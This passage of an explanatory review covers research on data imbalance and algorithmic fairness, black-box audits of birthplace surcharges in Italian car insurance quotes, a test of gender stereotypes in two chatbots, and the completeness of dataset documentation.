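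Mecati and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds tend to overestimate the risk, but suggest that this could serve "a prudential approach towards software discrimination". False alarms are tolerable if they only prompt a closer look. But a cautious test should miss few real cases, and these thresholds missed a quarter of them for sex and 40% for the other attributes.

### The problem of very small groups

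Even the moderate correlations for sex may come partly from how the researchers measured unfairness. They resampled each dataset before splitting it, so a minority that shrank in the training data also shrank in the test data. The heart disease dataset has 303 records, so a 1% minority is three people, and on average only about one of them ends up in the test data.

Suppose a model detects 80% of heart disease in both sexes, and the one minority member in the test is ill. The minority's true positive rate is 100% if the model detects the illness and 0% if it misses it. The measured difference between the sexes is then 20 or 80 percentage points, and 32 on average, although the model is equally good for both. In a balanced copy, the test portion has about 45 people of each sex, and if half of them are ill, chance produces an average difference of only about 10 points. Measured unfairness would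 therefore fall as the data became more balanced, even if the model never treated the sexes differently.

This would explain why the effects in the companion study appeared mostly in the small datasets. The effects could still be real, since a model trained on two or three women may well judge women badly. To separate the two explanations, the test data would need enough members of the minority.

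Resampling the dataset before splitting it can also put the same person in both the training and the test data, which makes that person easier to classify. This can happen because reducing one sex to 1% of the dataset while keeping the same number of rows requires repeating records of the other sex.

### Combinations of attributes and outcomes

In 2023, the group returned to the credit card data to study combinations of attributes. Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues, in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, asked three questions:

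- Can the balance and unfairness of a combined attribute be inferred from those of its parts?
- Does the balance of a combined attribute predict unfairness?
- Does it help to include the outcome when measuring balance?

The researchers combined sex with four levels of education to form eight classes, such as women with a university degree. They varied both attributes to produce 14,450 copies of the dataset and trained a logistic regression on each.

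The answer to the first question was mostly yes for balance. The scores for sex and education explained 94% of the variation in the combined Gini index, 88% for Shannon, 85% for Simpson and 54% for the imbalance ratio. They explained between 39% and 63% of the variation in unfairness. The result for balance depends on the experiment's design, however, because resampling by sex and by education changes the totals but largely preserves the link between the two, so that link is similar in every copy. In a dataset with almost no female graduates, the separate scores could still indicate good balance.

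On the second question, all the correlations for the combined attribute were negative, from −0.14 to −0.29. They were more consistent than those for education alone, which ranged from −0.15 to 0.05.

For the third question, the researchers split each class by whether the clients defaulted. With the Gini index, the correlations changed as follows.

| Attribute | True positive rates | With outcome | Positive decisions that prove right | With outcome |
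|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Education | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Sex and education | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.26 |

Including the outcome improved predictions of sufficiency failures but worsened predictions for the other two criteria. For sex and education combined, the imbalance ratio showed the reverse pattern. Mecati and colleagues therefore advise users to choose a fairness criterion first, then an index that suits it.

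A balance score that includes the outcome reflects both how each group fared, which ordinary balance measures miss, and how common the outcome is. About 22% of the clients defaulted. If there were equal numbers of men and women and both defaulted at that rate, the four combinations of sex and outcome would hold 39%, 39%, 11% and 11% of the records. The imbalance ratio would then be 0.28, below the 2021 study's 33% warning line, even though there was no disparity between men and women. The experiment also did not deliberately vary the default rates within groups, so it could not test whether the score detects differences in treatment. The researchers suggest altering the outcome variable in future work.

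The education data also show the limits of rebalancing. A balanced copy needs about 7,400 records at each education level, but only 123 clients had an education classed as "others". Resampling therefore has to turn each of these clients into about 60 records, and the extra records do not represent any new clients.

### Underrepresentation, label bias and proxies

An Italian-led team outside Turin avoided the small-group problem by leaving the test data alone. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, call the 2021 Turin study highly influential for their own work, but came to a different conclusion. They examined three flaws in data:

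- Underrepresentation: the training data contain too few records of a disadvantaged group.
- Label bias: the recorded outcomes are wrongly unfavourable to a group, for example because doctors missed illnesses in its members.
- Proxies: other features reveal a protected attribute, as a first name on a CV can reveal gender.

The researchers used five tabular datasets and two of medical images. After setting aside the test data, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some or all of that group's positive outcomes to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives results for logistic regression on the tabular data and a neural network on the images. Each figure is the average true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group.

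| Task and attribute | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
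| German loans, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the group changed the gap by at most 3 points. Removing all of it significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight tasks, and narrowed it for marital status. This is likely because the features predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. Changing the outcomes did far more damage in most tasks.

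Changing the outcomes did more damage where the data contained stronger proxies for a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of proxies by how well a model could identify the group from the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.9 for both census tasks, for crime rates and for chest X-rays, which had the largest gaps once all the positive outcomes had been changed. It was below 0.7 for COMPAS and employment, where the gap hardly moved. Without proxies, a model cannot identify the people whose outcomes were falsified, so it becomes harsher towards everyone. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues cut the census features from 13 to 5, which lowered the score for gender from 0.93 to 0.56 and weakened the effect of the changed outcomes.

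Ceccon and colleagues also argue that when outcomes are biased, a disadvantaged group may be better off left out of the training data. When they changed 20% of the group's positive outcomes, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight tasks. But most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and only the one for marital status was clearly larger. The researchers warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend saving scarce, well-labelled data about disadvantaged groups for testing.

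The two bodies of work only partly overlap. The Turin researchers asked whether a low balance score goes together with unfair output, whatever the reason, while Ceccon and colleagues asked whether removing a group from the training data causes unfairness. Ceccon and colleagues' measure also keeps the direction of each difference, so chance differences tend to cancel out over repeated runs, which cannot happen with the Turin measure. Ceccon and colleagues studied only attributes with two classes and did not test datasets as small as those with 303 or 395 records.

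The experiments largely agree where they overlap, which is in varying the share of women in the US census data. The Turin companion study found little unfairness even at extreme imbalance. The Padua-led experiment removed 80% of the women, leaving them at about 9% of the training data, below the level at which the companion study advises a warning. The gap in true positive rates rose by one point. The experiments therefore disagree mainly about small datasets, where it is unclear from the Turin results whether a minority was treated poorly or its treatment was hard to measure.

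## Audits of insurance prices and chatbots in use

The experiments on data balance used public records and models the researchers trained themselves. Insurers and chatbot companies keep their data and models secret, so the Turin group has tested their systems from outside. In a black-box audit, the auditor submits inputs that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's birthplace, and compares the outputs.

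Such an audit applies a different standard from independence, separation or sufficiency. Let f be the system, s and s′ two values of a protected attribute, and x everything else on the application. "Fairness through unawareness" then requires:

f(s, x) = f(s′, x)

Differences that exceed random variation show that a system fails this standard. Equal outputs are weaker evidence that it meets the standard, because the auditor may not have tested the profiles for which outputs differ. The test also doesn't detect indirect effects. For example, an insurer that ignored birthplace but charged more in districts where many migrants live would pass, even if migrants paid more on average.

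### How the insurance audits worked

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Italian car insurance prices using data from January 2024. The audit repeated and extended *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021), a study led from the University of Padua. Three of the earlier researchers also took part in the new audit. Both teams collected quotes from the same comparison website. *Auditing online software for bias* (Regragui, 2024), the master's thesis behind the newer audit, identifies the site as facile.it.

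Rondina and colleagues tested every combination of ten attributes: gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, marital status, education, profession, car, yearly mileage and claims record. This took 7,680 queries, compared with 2,160 in the earlier study. Each of the five birthplaces appears in 1,536 queries, and every invented driver born in Morocco has a counterpart born in Milan who differs only in birthplace. The researchers chose Morocco and China because their citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy.

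Prices can change during an audit. If the researchers had entered all the Milan-born drivers in the first week and all the Moroccan-born drivers in the second, a general price rise would have looked like discrimination. Both teams therefore sorted the queries into blocks, then randomised the order of the blocks and of the queries within each block. In the 2021 study, a block held 12 drivers who differed only in gender and birthplace.

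The teams also submitted some queries twice as controls. Any difference between the results in a control pair must come from something other than the driver, such as a price update or an experiment by the website. In the 2024 data, 98% of control pairs differed by no more than €5. In the 2021 study, this was true of the cheapest quote in 93% of control pairs, although the team ran controls for only 71 of its 180 blocks because of a design error.

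### Prices by birthplace and gender

For each matched pair of drivers, Rondina and colleagues compared the two drivers' cheapest quotes and the averages of their five cheapest quotes. A positive figure in the table means the first driver was quoted a higher price.

| Drivers compared | Cheapest quotes within €5 | Median difference, cheapest | Median difference, five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Morocco or Milan | 0% | €125 | €252 |
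| Born in China or Milan | 10% | €103 | €128 |
| Born in Naples or Milan | 10% | €29 | €113 |
| Born in Rome or Milan | 25% | €8 | €2 |
| Woman or man | 89% | €0 | €0 |
| Aged 25 or 32 | 1% | €64 | €211 |
| Living in Naples or Milan | 31% | €147 | €278 |
| No qualification or master's degree | 77% | €0 | €99 |
| Looking for work or employed | 70% | €0 | €22 |
| Identical (control pairs) | 98% | €0 | €0 |

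The surcharge for Moroccan-born drivers varied. In 5% of pairs, the Moroccan-born driver's cheapest quote was at least €539 higher than the other driver's, but in another 5% it was at least €255 lower.

Medians are safer here than averages. The average difference between control pairs was €7 on the cheapest quote, even though 98% of them agreed within €5, so the few that disagreed must have differed by several hundred euros. (The paper's running text also mixes up some averages. It gives €200 for drivers born in Morocco and €128 for residents of Naples, but in the tables these figures belong to drivers born in China and drivers born in Naples. The correct averages for the five cheapest quotes are €371 and €657.)

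The medians do not estimate how much Moroccan-born drivers in Italy overpay, because the design gives every combination of attributes equal weight. Half of the invented drivers have a claims class of 9 or 18, on a scale where 18 is worst, while few real Italian drivers are in a class worse than 4.

The median price difference between genders was zero, but some prices differed in each direction. On the five cheapest quotes, the middle 90% of differences ran from €61 in women's favour to €128 in men's, so the larger gaps were at women's expense. The same range for control pairs was zero. Rondina and colleagues conclude, as the 2021 study did, that neither gender has a systematic advantage. But their test on the five cheapest quotes was statistically significant, which suggests that where prices differed, one gender more often paid the higher price.

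The researchers suggest that education, profession and marital status may serve as proxies for age. Such proxies cannot explain the differences in the table, because both drivers in each pair are the same age and the insurer knows their age.

It is hard to tell whether discrimination grew between the two audits. The surcharge for being born in Naples barely changed on the cheapest quote, from €27 to €29, but rose from €53 to €113 on the five cheapest. Those five made up little more than half of the offers in 2020, when the website returned about nine quotes per driver, and nearly all of them in 2024, when it returned between five and six. The two teams also tested different foreign countries and mixes of drivers.

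The thesis also gives reason to doubt some of the details. Regragui analysed the same number of queries but reported a median surcharge of €102 on the cheapest quote for drivers born in Morocco. In her analysis, 92% of control pairs agreed within €5, but only 24% of gender pairs did. The paper reports 89% for gender pairs and does not explain the change. Both analyses found surcharges for drivers born in Morocco, China and Naples, so the birthplace result is more certain than the size of the gender effect.

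### Drivers who see fewer offers

A driver can also lose out when an insurer does not appear in the results. In the 2021 study, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes on average and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. One insurer always appeared for drivers living in Rome and Milan but for only 26% of those in Naples. Chance variation was much smaller, with identical queries differing by 0.17 quotes on average.

Italy's insurance regulator, IVASS, had noticed a similar pattern in 2014 when it tested six comparison websites with seven invented drivers. Some of the websites blamed technical timeouts, but these would not explain why one insurer appeared for everyone except 18-year-olds.

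The 2024 pattern was less consistent. One insurer quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco, and another only for Milan residents in the worst claims class. A third quoted for almost all drivers in that class and for none in the better ones. The earlier study had found the reverse for risky drivers.

Missing offers can also look like price differences. Fabris and colleagues examined the 5% of gender pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84% of them, the insurer with the man's cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results. The most extreme gaps therefore came mainly from differences in which insurers made offers, rather than from the same insurer charging the woman more.

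### Why a birthplace surcharge is not automatically illegal

EU law is clearest on gender. Directive 2004/113/EC forbids insurers from using it to set different premiums for individuals, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed the ban in the *Test-Achats* case in 2011. Insurers may still record customers' gender and base prices on other factors that correlate with it. For example, the European Commission's guidelines allow them to price by engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

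On discrimination by nationality, Rondina and colleagues cite Article 16 of the motor insurance rules, as amended by *Directive (EU) 2021/2118*. The amendment took effect on 23 December 2023, a few weeks before they collected their data. According to its preamble, insurers who use claims histories to set premiums should not discriminate by nationality. But the website asks for birthplace, and a person born in Morocco may be an Italian citizen.

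EU law also forbids discrimination by ethnic origin, but birthplace alone does not establish it. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender had asked customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association for extra proof of identity. According to vLex's *The definition of discrimination*, the court treated birthplace as only one of several factors in ethnic origin and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) repeated in a Danish housing case that a single factor, such as country of birth, is not enough. But it left the national court to decide whether there was ethnic discrimination in that case, Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark* reports. The Danish law counted "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", a broader criterion than birthplace.

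Italian authorities have gone further, though mainly through recommendations. In 2010, a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued an insurer for charging him 30% more because of his citizenship. The national anti-discrimination office, UNAR, then asked insurers to charge Italians and foreigners the same, other things being equal. In 2014, IVASS invited insurers to stop taking country of birth into account. A birthplace surcharge conflicts with this guidance, but whether it breaks the law depends on the facts of the case.

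### How insurers responded

After the 2021 study, a reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* repeated the test with invented drivers and found the practice at four insurers: Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te. Only Genertel and Mps replied to questions.

Genertel denied using birthplace to set prices and said invented details could produce a profile not reflected in its databases. IVASS also uses invented drivers, and the Padua researchers answered that the method is sound if the profiles are plausible. By Genertel's reasoning, they said, an insurer would give an invalid quote to any new customer whose details were not yet in its database.

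Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace are a lower risk because they drive less and on quieter roads. That reasoning would justify a discount for a Moroccan-born driver living in Milan, but the audits mostly found surcharges for drivers born abroad.

An insurer had earlier told UNAR that birthplace was a proxy for the country where a person learned to drive. Fabris and colleagues tested one company's own website separately and could largely rule out this explanation there. The site's form asked when the driver had moved to Italy, and their invented drivers had arrived two years before getting a licence. The surcharges for drivers born in Ghana and Laos remained. Four of the nine insurers in the 2021 study did not appear to use birthplace or gender at all, which suggests that insurers can do business without them.

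According to AlgorithmWatch, the insurer Linear stopped using birthplace to set prices after a Bologna court issued a decree in 2018. Regragui names Linear among the six insurers in the 2024 data, but the published price comparisons combine all six, so they do not show which ones charged by birthplace.

### Gender stereotypes in Italian chatbots

The group has also audited chatbots from the outside. For *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), Giachino, Rondina and colleagues collected 3,600 answers in Italian from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Google's gemini-1.5-flash. Both companies have since released newer models, so the results describe an earlier generation.

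The researchers adapted the prompts from WinoBias, an English test built on pronouns that could refer to either of two people. One prompt said, in translation, that a manager and an assistant talked on the phone because "she" was late for the morning shift, and asked who was late. The sentence doesn't show which of them was late, and both job titles, unlike many in Italian, have the same form for men and women.

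The researchers combined five such sentences with three pairs of jobs, putting each pair in both orders and using both "he" and "she", which made 60 prompts. They sent each prompt to each model 30 times, then calculated how often the model chose each job for each pronoun. For example, ChatGPT chose the manager in 9 of 300 answers to prompts with "she", so P(manager | she) = 0.03. The table shows how often each model chose the senior job.

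| Senior job (and alternative) | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" | ChatGPT, "he" | ChatGPT, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager (assistant) | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| School principal (teacher) | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef (sous-chef) | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

A model with no gender preference could favour one job over the other, but would do so equally for both pronouns. The evidence of bias is therefore the gap between the pronouns, which ranged from 25 to 91 percentage points and had the same direction in all six comparisons. A high share of female teachers is not in itself a sign of bias, because both models chose the teacher over the principal most of the time even for "he". Giachino and colleagues describe ChatGPT as slightly more unbalanced overall, but this depends on the results for the manager and assistant, since Gemini had the wider gap for the principal and teacher.

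The study is narrower than its number of answers suggests, because it repeats prompts 30 times. Repetition measures how consistently a model answers a prompt, but not whether the pattern extends to other jobs or sentences. The published totals also combine sentences about being late with sentences about receiving an award.

Each prompt ended with a request for a short answer, to discourage evasive replies. A request for brevity also makes a model less likely to give the best reply, that the answer cannot be determined from the sentence. The researchers excluded the replies, under 2%, that were too vague to classify. The test therefore measures which guess a model makes when pressed to choose, and this may not predict its behaviour in a real task. Giachino and colleagues cite work by Morehouse and colleagues in which GPT-4 strongly associated jobs with genders but did not necessarily write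 biased cover letters.

### Documentation of public datasets

Documentation for public datasets often omits how they were made, even though these datasets should be easier to examine than the data behind a commercial system. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI Repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023) checked 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They recorded whether each dataset's download page covered the items on a checklist drawn mostly from an earlier proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets*. About 95% of the pages described earlier uses of the data, but only 53% explained how the data were collected. Three of the 100 mentioned possible bias or offensive content, and two advised against particular uses. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent. Very few pages covered more than half of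 the items. The researchers looked only at the download pages, so information given only in an accompanying article counted as missing. They also note that popular datasets tend to date from a time when documentation received less attention.

### Tracing unequal output to its cause

The audits found unequal output but did not connect it to imbalanced training data. Drivers give their birthplace on the insurance form, so an insurer can add a surcharge for it by hand. The quotes would look the same if a model had learned the surcharge instead, whether because of too few records of foreign-born drivers, a real difference in their past claims, or something else.

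On the website that Fabris and colleagues tested separately in the 2021 study, drivers born in Ghana and Laos faced the same median surcharge over Milan-born drivers, €213, and the same surcharge at the 95th percentile, €1,116. About 49,500 Ghanaian citizens lived in Italy at the time, but only 69 Laotian citizens did. The insurer could hardly have estimated the risk of Laos-born drivers from its own records. The matching figures suggest that it treated the two countries as one category, which hints at a deliberate rule. A shortage of data may still have played a part, since an insurer with few customers from each country has a reason to group them.

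The causes of the chatbot results are equally hard to trace. The models may have learned from texts that mention more male managers than female ones, a form of imbalance, or from texts that describe men and women differently, regardless of how many of each they mention. The companies' later adjustments to the models could also have strengthened or weakened the pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change the training data and retrain the models, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial chatbot.
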